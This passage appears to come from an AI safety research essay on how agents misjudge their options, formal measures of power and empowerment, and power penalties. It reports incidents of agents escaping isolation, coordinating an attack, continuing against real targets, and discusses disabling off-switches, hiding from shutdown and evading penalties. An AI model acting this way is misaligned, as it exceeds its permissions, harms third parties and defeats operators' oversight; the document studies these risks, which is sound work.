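where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is 30 percent, stating 30 percent earns 0.79 on average and stating 90 percent earns only 0.43, so accurate estimates earn the most. On household tasks in a text simulation, training reduced the typical gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to below 0.12.

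The trained model could predict from the first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at distinguishing failing from successful attempts at the same task. It had apparently learned which tasks are hard for it, but much less about detecting when an attempt is going wrong. This is a serious limitation for an agent whose options change while it works.

### Forecasts of time by current models

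Most of these models are at least a generation old. For current ones, the best evidence comes from forecasts of their own running times. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, then measured the times in separate runs. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three models, but the median run took 13 minutes for Fable, 10 for Astra and 6 for Sol. Sol's forecasts were too high 83 percent of the time, Astra's 66 percent and Fable's 63 percent.

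These models underestimate how fast they are, whereas the older models overestimated how often they would succeed. Both results can be true, because an agent can finish quickly and be wrong. Together they show that "overconfident" is too simple a description of how models misjudge themselves.

Astra's forecasts of its own running time were typically off by a factor of 2.9. When the prompt told Astra how long to work, its running time was off by a factor of only 1.18. A model can be good at controlling something it predicts badly, so a poor forecast is weak evidence that the model lacks an ability.

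### Foreseeing what a new tool would allow

All these predictions are about a fixed setup. Searches of the research literature up to October 2026 found no direct test of whether a model can predict what a new tool or scaffold would let it do.

Several studies come close to testing whether a model can predict how much a tool or scaffold would help it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 18 environments in which an agent has to judge whether it needs a tool. It might need one because a sum is too large, it lacks a fact, or it can't reliably carry out a long procedure. The benchmark tests whether the model recognizes its limits without the tool, but not whether it knows how much the tool would help. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) tests whether five frontier models can predict the scores that 288 ideas for improving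 machine-learning programs would produce. The models predicted the effects of changes to other programs, not to their own scaffolds.

In *Self-Harness* (2026), an agent changes its own scaffold, and the changes improved the results of all three models tested. The agent studies its past failures and proposes a small change to address each pattern it finds. Proposing a change involves some expectation that it will help, but the agent has to fail first, so the improvement is weak evidence of foresight. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the harnesses of Fable and Astra and measured how closely the agents then kept to a requested time, but they collected the forecasts only in the usual harnesses.

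In a simple, direct test, researchers would ask a model to estimate its chance of success on a set of tasks, describe a new tool, ask again, and then measure its success rate with and without the tool. With Astra, they could describe the two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses and ask it to predict its score in each. If it predicted similar scores at low effort, it would have failed to predict most of the difference between 17.5 and 98.0 percent.

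### Three ways to be wrong about an option

In several incidents in 2026, agents' environments differed from what people or models had assumed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes misconfigured tests in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organizations, although the prompt stated that they had no internet access. Anthropic says the models at first thought those systems were part of the exercise. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate in July, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

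An agent may not know that an option exists. The OpenAI agents could have communicated before any of them tried to. METR reports that they often reacted with great excitement when they found each other, which suggests that their earlier plans had not included cooperation. OpenAI's staff had evidently not expected the agents to cooperate either.

An agent may know about an option but misjudge how well it can use that option. Kaddour and colleagues studied models that had the tools and a description of the bug, but when these models reviewed the finished fixes, they predicted success at 2.1 to 3.5 times the actual rate.

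An agent can also know what it could do and how well it could do it, but be wrong about whether its actions have real effects. This was the Claude models' main error. Claude Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet but rejected the idea, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Its training data presumably ended earlier, so a genuine date would look staged. This error doesn't explain everything that happened, because Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was real. A newer research model stopped once it reached the same conclusion.

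Each error needs different evidence to correct it. A tool description or exploration can reveal an option the model has missed, and a record of successes and failures can at least partly correct its view of its own skill. Neither helps much in telling whether an action's effects are real, because the action can succeed in the same way in a good simulation and in the world. Anthropic adds that test environments commonly include realistic details, so such details are not clear evidence that a target is real.

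### What behaviour reveals about representation

If a model writes out a plan that uses a tool and describes the expected result, that is good evidence that it represents using the tool as an option by that point. Weaker signs are easy to misread.

A model may represent an option and still not use it, because it refuses, chooses another, or fails to act on information it has. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) finds this last failure in tool calls, and reports that it can cause more errors than failing to recognize that a tool is necessary. Successful use doesn't establish that the model represented the option beforehand, since it can output a working command out of habit or discover the option one step before using it.

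Stated probabilities seem more direct. Barkan and colleagues take the close match between stated confidence and decisions as a sign that models report their confidence reliably. But their prompt asked for the probability and then the decision in the same reply. The model may have based its decision on the number it had just written, even if it would have used a different estimate without being asked for one. Comparing these decisions with ones made without a stated probability would help settle this.

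Researchers also disagree about whether a model has any special access to facts about itself. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models to predict how often they would show various behaviours. The predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.19 when the models saw their own measured history, and at 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. An outside model, Claude Sonnet 4, reached 0.28 from the same histories, so the useful information was in the histories. By contrast, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour did better than other models fine-tuned to predict the same behaviour. That points to some privileged access, but it doesn't show that the models are explicitly aware of how they process information.

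A stronger behavioural test would change only what the model is told about an option and measure the choices the model makes before it can use that option. In the contract experiment, researchers could tell half of the models that they will have a debugger once they accept a contract. If those models accept more of the contracts that a debugger would help with, and no more of the others, their estimates take the debugger into account. If their choices are no different, they may have failed to represent the debugger, or they may have expected it to make no difference.

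## How the same model's power changes with its scaffold

People would ordinarily say an agent's power is all the options it has, including those it doesn't know about. Researchers have tried to define power mathematically, and their definitions differ in how they treat options the agent has but would never find. Better scaffolds often work by making such options usable, so whether a scaffold has made a model more powerful depends partly on the definition.

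### Two formal measures

Both of the main definitions start from a simple mathematical picture, the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and together these determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in every state. A goal is a reward function $R$, which gives each state a number. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, with rewards $t$ steps ahead counting for less by a factor of $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1:

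$$V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

The optimal value $V_R^*$ is the value under the best possible policy for that goal. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They draw goals from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and average the optimal values:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

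Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect, and the fraction in front turns a total into an average per step.

Suppose an agent stands in a hall and has to enter one of $n$ rooms and stay there. If each room's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the best room is worth $n/(n+1)$ on average. The agent's POWER is therefore 1/2 with one room, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three.

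The average depends on which goals it includes. In a discussion after a talk in June 2020, the forum user habryka pointed out to Alexander Turner (TurnTrout on the Alignment Forum) that power disappears from the average if one picks strange enough goals, such as wanting to be unable to do anything. Turner replied that he used a neutral distribution that favours no state over another. The paper also has a more general result. If one state offers copies of all the useful options of a second state, it has at least as much POWER as the second for at least half of the ways of shuffling rewards among the states.

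More POWER doesn't necessarily help with most goals. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Turner imagined someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot. Getting an upgrade that adds that spot would give this person slightly more control over the future, but it would be a wasted step for reaching nearly every destination. Likewise, a new tool can make an AI system more powerful without changing its score on a benchmark whose tasks don't need the tool.

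The other measure, empowerment, leaves goals out. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry about a later state $S'$:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

The mutual information $I$ is how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state, and the maximum is taken over all probability distributions over actions. With two rooms to choose from, the agent's empowerment is 1 bit, and with four it is 2 bits. If every door led to a random room, its empowerment would be zero, because knowing which door the agent chose would not help predict where it ended up.

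*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, a 2014 paper, stresses that the measure concerns an agent's potential actions, not its actual ones. *Empowerment* (2013) notes that an agent trying to stay empowered would not act with the probabilities that reach the maximum. In the hall with four rooms, the maximum comes from entering each room a quarter of the time, but an agent that prefers one room would enter it more often.

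### Options no real agent would find

POWER is calculated from the best policy for each goal, however hard that policy would be to find. In the talk, TurnTrout describes a person facing a dozen soldiers who are about to shoot. Human brains are not secure systems, so there is probably some strange series of twitches that would incapacitate everyone watching. The optimal policy for almost any goal would begin with those twitches, so the person's average optimal value is still high, even though the person is nearly powerless by any ordinary standard. The paper also gives the example of a policy under which the reader picks the winning lottery ticket.

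Empowerment has the same problem, because an outcome adds to the maximum even if the agent would never think of the action that produces it.

Turner's solution was to ask how well the algorithm that chooses a person's actions could achieve many goals, rather than how well the person could possibly achieve them. The algorithm takes a goal and a history of observations and returns a policy. A human-level algorithm would not return the twitches, so the person facing the soldiers has little power.

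An appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper makes this precise with a function, pol, which takes a goal and returns the best policy the agent knows for it. For $\gamma$ below 1,

$$\mathrm{POWER}^{\mathrm{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\gamma)\,V_R^{\mathrm{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma)\right]$$

where $s'$ is the state after the agent's first action, and the average again covers all the goals. If pol always returns an optimal policy, this is the same as ordinary POWER.

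The appendix illustrates the difference with an environment that has two branches and a huge number of possible actions. On the left branch, half of the actions lead to ending 1 and half to ending 2. On the right branch, one action leads to ending 3, another leads to ending 4, and all the rest lead to ending 5. An agent that explores at random soon learns how to reach endings 1, 2 and 5, but will almost certainly never find the actions that lead to 3 and 4. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1 and only the ending matters, the agent's power is as follows.

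| What the agent knows | Power at the start | Power on the left branch | Power on the right branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Everything except the two rare actions | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Everything | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |

The environment is the same in all three rows. Ordinary POWER always uses the last row, so it rates the right branch higher even for an agent that could do more on the left.

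For an AI system built on a language model, pol includes more than the weights. The prompt, the memory and the token budget all affect which actions the system takes for a given goal, so two scaffolds around the same weights amount to two versions of pol. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 in the harness that preserved its memory, although the games allowed the same moves in both. If a game's possible moves and results are all that matter, Astra was equally powerful both times. On Turner's alternative it was much more powerful in the second harness. (The score is only a rough stand-in for either quantity, because the games all set the same kind of goal.)

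Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, objected at the talk that a trained agent usually comes from a learning algorithm and has no obvious place to specify a goal. For example, an agent trained on an Atari game just plays that game. Turner granted this and described his proposal as a conceptual tool. The proposal fits language models better, because a user can write a new goal into the prompt. But a model may refuse some goals, and an average over goals would then reflect both the system's abilities and its refusals. Fine-tuning that removed the refusals would look like a large gain in power, even if the model had learned nothing.

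### Which policies count as findable

Ben Pace said after the talk that it relied heavily on the idea of an attainable policy, and asked how anyone could measure which policies a given agent can find. He could not see how to tell this for humans. He also worried that an AI system might at some point discover a trick that suddenly gave it much more control.

Turner suggested giving the algorithm only a limited history of observations, or making it stop searching after a certain time, though he said he had no clean answers yet. The caps that evaluators put on tokens, time and money are limits of this kind. They let evaluators determine how much power a system has at a given budget, but that amount changes with the budget.

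One can also avoid drawing a line at all. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want AI systems to protect people's power, so they need a measure that suits people as they are. They assume that a person sometimes acts out of habit and otherwise tends to choose the better-looking actions, with a parameter that controls how reliably. An option that the person would rarely take then counts for little, and one that the person would never take counts for nothing. The measure is

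$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $V(s,g)$ is the chance that the person reaches goal $g$ when trying to, and $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which rewards reliability. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth $\log_2(4 \times \tfrac{1}{4}) = 0$ bits.

The same formula could describe an AI system if measured success rates replaced the assumptions about habits. If a system reaches each of four goals half the time when asked to, it has 0 bits of power. If a scaffold that checks the system's work makes all four successes certain, the system has 2 bits. By this measure, a system gains power when an existing ability becomes dependable, even though no new goal has become possible.

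### Is a known escape plan already power?

Rob Miles asked how power could ever change over time. An AI confined to a box seems to gain power when it escapes, but if it has already thought of a good escape plan, it arguably has that power while still inside.

Turner called this the big issue with defining power through optimal value. An agent with consistent beliefs already counts its future gains in its present estimate. If it gives its plan a 50 percent chance of working, and expects its power to be 0.9 if the plan works and 0.3 if it fails, its estimate now should be 0.6. The attempt will move that figure up or down, but the agent can't expect it to rise on average. Turner's example of a real gain was an agent that thinks escape is too hard until somebody lets it out.

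Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move with certainty between two states in one step, in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that limit is 0.01, so an agent just inside an unlocked door has nearly the same POWER as one just outside it.

Miles's question matters for scaffolds because an agent with a shell may be able to write or install some of its own upgrades. If the agent would find an upgrade and could make it quickly, most of the extra power was already there, but if it would never have thought of the upgrade, the person who supplies it adds that power. Sharkey and colleagues' terms only partly separate these cases. The upgrade is outside the system's contextual capabilities in both, and whether it is reachable depends on whether "reachable" means what the system could obtain or what it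 would manage to obtain.

### Estimating influence from behaviour

Nobody can list every state and action available to an agent that browses the web. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead estimate how much influence an agent exerts in recorded runs. Their measure, effective empowerment, replaces the maximum over all possible behaviour with the agent's real policy:

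$$\mathcal{E}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s_t}\left[I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action in state $s_t$, and $s_*$ is a later state picked at random from the same run, with nearer states more likely.

If an agent goes left at a fork in half of its runs and right in the other half, and ends up in different places as a result, it uses 1 bit of influence there. If it always goes left, it uses none, even if it could have gone right. The goals must therefore vary between runs, or a competent agent with one fixed goal would look powerless. Song and colleagues sampled goals at random or had a language model write extra ones, but the calculation uses only what the agent saw and did.

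In a small game one can count how often each action leads to each later state. Counting fails with text, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe one state in two ways. Song and colleagues' program, EELMA, first turns each piece of text into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions end up close together. It then learns two scores by practising on real later observations mixed with unrelated ones from other runs. One score reflects how well the current observation predicts the later one, and the other how well the observation and the action predict it together. Subtracting the first from the second leaves an estimate of

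$$\log \frac{P(s_* \mid s_t, a_t)}{P(s_* \mid s_t)}$$

which is what the action added. If knowing the action doubles the probability of what later happened, for example from 1/4 to 1/2, the action contributed 1 bit. The average over many moments is the estimate of effective empowerment.

Song and colleagues checked EELMA on two games small enough for direct calculation. In Gridworld, an agent moves around a grid, sometimes pushing boxes, to reach a given square. In the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks between three rods without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. EELMA's estimates ranked individual states much as the direct calculation did, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. The estimates also made sense in Gridworld, where an agent walled in by fixed boxes scored lowest, one with an open route scored higher, and one that could push the boxes scored highest.

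The evidence that EELMA stays accurate when wording varies is mixed. When another model reworded the descriptions of Gridworld, the average estimate hardly changed (0.149 bits before and 0.155 after, compared with a true value of 0.134). For the Tower of Hanoi, the main text reports small errors after rewording, but an appendix gives an average estimate of 0.025 bits where the true value was 0.295.

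Song and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate empowerment from a written definition and a summary of observed moves. They report that its answers were 10 to 25 times too high. But they told the model to give scores from 0 to 10, with 3.25 as an example of a good answer, so much of the error may come from comparing those scores with values in bits.

### Taking away reasoning and memory

Song and colleagues changed one component at a time to see how the rest of the system affects influence. The Gridworld tests used a four-by-four grid with six movable boxes, and the Tower of Hanoi tests used four disks.

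Removing the instruction to reason step by step cut effective empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Without written reasoning steps, the agent's moves had little consistent effect on where it ended up. Memory made a smaller difference. Showing the agent its last three responses instead of none raised effective empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits. Average rewards rose and fell with effective empowerment.

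A clear example of a scaffold changing a model's power comes from WebArena, a set of imitation websites for testing browser agents. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from an online shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on another page and enter them before it could do anything else.

| System | Successful logins | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with one step of memory | 137 | 182 |
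| GPT-4o with no memory | 0 | 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini with one step of memory | 0 | 182 |

Twenty runs is a small sample, but it is enough to show that GPT-4o would rarely log in without memory. If its true success rate were 14 percent, it would have only about a 5 percent chance of failing all twenty. It probably fails because, after reading the password and moving to the login page, it no longer has the password in its prompt. With one step of memory, it can copy the password into each response until it needs it. GPT-4o-mini's failures show that memory alone was not enough.

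The paper describes the password page as hidden, but the WebArena prompt in its appendix includes the page's address. If the agents in this test received that prompt, the result is weak evidence that GPT-4o can search for credentials, but it is still good evidence about memory.

EELMA also scored typing valid credentials at login higher than typing invalid ones, with averages of 0.268 and −0.094 bits. True mutual information is never negative, so the negative average is an estimation error around a value near zero. Passwords accounted for most of the reliable difference. Valid usernames also scored higher than invalid ones, but the agent typed only 22 invalid usernames, too few to rule out chance.

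Developers already used step-by-step prompts and memory before OpenAI released GPT-4o, so these experiments measure how much performance drops without a known component, rather than gains that people discovered after release. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones that reason without being told to would presumably lose less from the change of prompt.

### Used and maximum influence

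An agent can't use more influence than its environment allows. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove this for a version of empowerment in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far. The limit holds because it is the maximum over a set of behaviours that includes the agent's actual behaviour. This maximum already assumes perfect memory of the past, so giving an agent better memory can raise the influence it uses but not the limit.

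The difference between the two quantities is one possible measure of unused power. Song and colleagues compared them in their two games. They calculated the maximum with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts from a set of action probabilities, shifts probability towards actions with distinctive results, and repeats this until the information stops growing. As they added boxes or disks, the rules stayed the same but the agents became worse at exploiting what the rules allowed. Effective empowerment fell relative to the maximum, and average rewards fell too.

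The calculation found where each action leads by sampling sequences of later moves. If those moves were random, the result is not a strict upper bound, because an agent that chooses its second move purposefully can make its first move matter more than random play would.

A new tool complicates the comparison because it also changes the maximum. The table uses the earlier example of the hall with rooms and assumes that the agent divides its visits equally among the rooms it can find.

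| Situation | Rooms available | Rooms the agent finds | Maximum | Used | Unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4 | 2 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| With better memory | 4 | 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| With a key it ignores | 8 | 2 | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| With a key it uses for some rooms | 8 | 4 | 3 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |

In the last row, the agent finds twice as many rooms as at first, yet its unused power is the same. Unused power can even grow when the agent hasn't changed, as it does with the ignored key. An evaluator who measured the gap before somebody added the key could not have included the four extra rooms. If the key had been in the hall from the start, the maximum over a long enough period would already have been 3 bits, which is another form of Miles's question.

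Unused power is also different from latent capability. An agent may leave a room unvisited because it has no reason to go there, and that doesn't need to be fixed with a scaffold. The maximum is unknown for websites and other open environments, and Song and colleagues calculated it only for the games.

### When influence is not ability

Song and colleagues hoped that effective empowerment would track how well agents do across many tasks. In three of the four kinds of WebArena site, it correlated strongly with rewards that favour quick success (0.83 to 0.94). Across all sixteen combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. On an imitation of Reddit, OpenAI's o3 completed 18 tasks and GPT-4o completed 15, although o3's estimated empowerment was about half as large. o3 took more steps to succeed, which lowered its reward.

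On the shopping site, influence and reward were unrelated. The tasks there included reasoning about prices, and an agent can visit every page in a shop and still work out the wrong price range.

The measure failed more seriously in tests of customer service with tools. Three Qwen models ranked in the expected order on airline tasks, with the largest highest, but the order reversed on retail tasks, where they completed only 3 to 7 percent. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls, and each produced its own error message. Because the calls predicted the messages that followed, the estimator counted them as influence, even though they gave the agents no control over anything that mattered to a customer.

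Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain why a better estimator would not remove this problem. If a control panel were rewired so that each button consistently triggered its own wrong result, the buttons would carry as much information as before, but someone who relied on the labels would fail at every goal. In simulations of random environments, their measures of influence and goal attainment were correlated, but agreed on which state was best only about half the time.

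Qwen2.5-32B's result on the imitation of Reddit is harder to judge. The model left the test site in 43 of 106 runs, most often for the real Reddit. It failed its tasks, but the variety of pages it reached raised its estimated empowerment. Song and colleagues treat the score as inflated, which is right if the aim is to predict success on those tasks. But access to the real internet, which the test was not supposed to allow, matters to an evaluator who wants to know what an agent can affect, and a record of task failures alone would not have shown it. Evaluators can't distinguish this case from the invalid tool calls by the estimate alone, so someone still has to read the runs.

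## How a power penalty misses options the agent does not represent

Some researchers propose subtracting a penalty from an agent's reward whenever an action changes what the agent could achieve, so that it learns not to gain power. The size of the penalty depends on an estimate of what the agent could achieve, which the agent itself makes in the best-known proposal. If a new tool or scaffold opens an option that the estimate omits, the penalty doesn't account for that option.

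### The attainable-utility penalty

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the problem that designers often reward the wrong thing. A factory robot with a badly chosen reward might break expensive equipment, and correcting the reward afterwards would not repair the equipment. The paper's method, attainable utility preservation, is meant to preserve the robot's ability to pursue many other goals, because this will often preserve its ability to pursue the goal its designers should have given it.

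The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal $R_i$, the Q-value $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the total reward the agent can expect for that goal if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursues the goal as well as it can. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing for one step. The agent's reward becomes

$$R_{\mathrm{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a)-Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

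where $R(s,a)$ is the reward for the task itself. The top of the fraction adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects compared with doing nothing. Dividing by the value of doing nothing makes the result independent of the units, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the change counts.

The penalty counts gains in the agent's Q-values as well as losses. Suppose the agent predicts that its designers will switch it off unless it hides. It could achieve nothing once switched off, so hiding raises its Q-values compared with doing nothing. A penalty on losses alone would not apply to hiding.

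Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids where the agent could move in four directions or stay still. In one grid, an ordinary agent took the direct path to its goal and pushed a crate into a corner from which nobody could retrieve it. An agent with the penalty reached the goal without trapping the crate, even when the penalty used only five random auxiliary goals.

### Where the estimates come from

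Perfect Q-values would take every option into account, but the agent had to learn its values by exploring. After taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, it updated each estimate:

$$Q_{R_i}(s,a) \leftarrow Q_{R_i}(s,a) + \alpha\Big(R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{R_i}(s',a') - Q_{R_i}(s,a)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Each update changes only the value of the action the agent has tried. The agent acted at random for 4,000 episodes, then took a random action about a fifth of the time for another 2,000. If one of the grids had contained a lever that opened another room, and the agent had never pulled it, no estimate would have included the room. Moving next to the lever would then have looked no more powerful than standing still.

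Turner and colleagues prove that the learned penalty converges to the correct one if the set of states and actions is finite and the agent never stops exploring. In the grids, the agent had all five actions from the start and only had to learn their effects. The proof does not cover actions added after training.

A correct world model alone would not have solved the problem either. Some agents in the experiments planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid but still took their auxiliary Q-values from the agent that had learned by exploring.

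Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied the penalty to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which an agent can easily destroy fragile patterns of green cells. With a single auxiliary goal and the default settings, the agent earned 98 percent as much reward as one without the penalty and caused just over half as much damage. A neural network supplied the auxiliary Q-values, and the paper describes them as a stand-in for the optimal ones. The researchers trained this network for a million steps, then froze it while the agent's policy trained for another 3.9 million, so nothing the policy learned in that time affected the estimates.

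The SafeLife results also suggest that poor estimates weaken the penalty. When the researchers trained on 16 levels and drew the auxiliary goal from a 16-dimensional summary of the game instead of a one-dimensional one, the damage score rose from 2.89 to 4.25, compared with 4.45 for an agent with no penalty. The more complicated goals were harder to learn, which the researchers presume made the Q-value estimates worse. But changing the summary also changed the goal, so bad estimates may not explain the whole difference.

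### Penalizing gains in the agent's own goal

In 2020, Turner proposed a version without auxiliary goals. He was thinking of a much more capable agent, which might cheat by building a machine that holds it back whenever it pursues an auxiliary goal. Its auxiliary Q-values would stay constant while it gained as much power as it liked for its real goal. He therefore suggested penalizing gains in the agent's ability to achieve the real goal:

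$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\big(\mathbb{E}[V_R(s')]-\mathbb{E}[V_R(s'')],\,0\big)}{V_R(s)-Q_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

$V_R$ is the value of the best plan for the agent's own goal, $s'$ is the state after the action, and $s''$ is the state after doing nothing. Immediate reward doesn't count toward the penalty, so the agent can do useful work as long as this doesn't leave it better placed for the future. The denominator is what the agent loses by doing nothing for one step.

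On a grid with an off-switch, an agent with the original penalty disabled the switch whenever $\lambda$ was 1 or less. With the new penalty, it did so only when $\lambda$ was 0.125 or less. Critics objected that one grid was too little evidence, and Turner accepted that he had not thoroughly validated the idea. Critics also described an AI system that designs viruses in a laboratory. The penalty would not apply to an accidental release if the release did not help the system design more viruses, but it would apply to reading a biology textbook. Another critic described an agent that builds a second agent to pursue the goal and restrain the first. Nothing the first agent does then affects its own prospects, so its penalty stays at zero. Turner did not consider the formula safe for a highly advanced agent.

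Even if these loopholes could be closed, the new version would still depend on the agent's own estimates. If the agent sees no use for a new tool, the two expected values in the formula are equal and the penalty is zero.

### A credential and a browser

In this invented example, a software agent earns a reward of 1 for completing a task on a company's website. The site displays a login credential once, and the agent has to save it to finish the task. The only auxiliary goal is to reach some records on another of the company's servers, and $\lambda$ is 0.67, as in the grid experiments. For simplicity, doing nothing earns no task reward, and only the reward for this step matters.

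The agent learned its estimates when it had no browser. The credential was then useless for reaching the records, so both Q-values are 0.2 and the net reward is

$$1 - 0.67 \times \frac{|0.2-0.2|}{0.2} = 1$$

The developer then adds a browser, with which the credential opens the records. Keeping the credential is now worth 0.8 for the auxiliary goal, while doing nothing is still worth 0.2. The scaled difference is 3, and an accurate calculation gives

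$$1 - 0.67 \times \frac{|0.8-0.2|}{0.2} = -1.01$$

An agent with accurate estimates would do nothing. An agent with the old estimates would keep the credential at no penalty.

A stale estimate can also make an agent too cautious. If the developer removes the browser and the agent still values the credential at 0.8, it will refuse a harmless action.

Overconfidence would weaken the penalty even if it affected every action equally. If the agent overestimates both accurate values by 0.2, they become 1.0 and 0.4. The difference is still 0.6, but the agent now divides it by 0.4, so the scaled difference falls from 3 to 1.5 and the net reward rises to −0.005. A slightly more overconfident agent would keep the credential. Language models have often overestimated their chances of success, so this matters for any penalty that relies on their predictions.

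The example also depends on the site showing the credential only once. If the credential stayed on the page, an agent that did nothing could still save it one step later. With the discount factor of 0.996 from the grid experiments, doing nothing would have a value of about 0.797, and the penalty would be almost zero.

Turner and colleagues found this problem with their off-switch. For an auxiliary goal of staying on, disabling the switch immediately is worth 250 and waiting one step first is worth 249, so the penalty before scaling is only 1. They fixed this by having the agent predict several steps of inaction and compare the results. This prediction can include a delayed effect only if the agent's model contains that effect.

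### When the operator supplies the power

An agent with perfect estimates can also gain power without a penalty. Suppose the operator installs a tool that opens the records without any credential. Doing nothing is now worth 0.8 as well, so keeping the credential makes no difference:

| Situation | Value of keeping the credential | Value of doing nothing | Scaled difference | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
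| No browser | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Browser, old estimates | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Browser, accurate estimates | 0.8 | 0.2 | 3 | −1.01 |
| Operator's tool, accurate estimates | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The agent's ability to reach the records has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, but the penalty does not count this increase because it compares each action with doing nothing at the same moment, and the agent has the tool either way.

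The tool also reduces the penalty for later gains. Before the operator installed it, an action that raised the agent's value from 0.2 to 0.3 had a scaled difference of 0.5, before multiplying by $\lambda$. Afterwards, an action that raises the value from 0.8 to 0.9 has a scaled difference of 0.125. Turner recognized that the original formula penalizes the same gain less as an agent becomes more powerful, so he changed the denominator in his later version. Gains by an already powerful agent may also be the most dangerous. Turner suspected that an agent could get from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful and taking basic security precautions, but that getting from 0.9 to 0.99 would probably involve taking power away from people.

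Turner and colleagues compared each action with doing nothing at that step, which avoided problems they found with two other baselines. When they measured change from the starting state, the agent stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone. When they compared each state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted, the agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back so that it would break after all.

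The zero penalty for the operator's tool is acceptable if the penalty is meant to stop the agent from seeking power, because the operator chose to supply the tool. If the penalty is meant to limit how much power the system has, it fails, and someone has to assess the tool separately, as in the audits that Sharkey and colleagues propose for new affordances.

### Can an agent seek an option it does not represent?

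A defender of the penalty can reply that an agent cannot deliberately seek an option it does not represent. If it sees no use for a credential, it has no power-seeking reason to keep it. A penalty that uses the same estimates as the agent's planning will cover the gains the agent plans for, which are the main worry about an agent that schemes to accumulate resources. Even if the agent does not foresee the exact use of a credential, it may expect that credentials generally give access to something, and then at least some of the auxiliary values should rise.

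But in the example, the agent keeps the credential because the task rewards it for doing so. The gain in power is accidental, but the penalty should prevent accidental effects too. For example, an agent that pushes a crate into a corner usually does so as a side effect of pursuing its goal.

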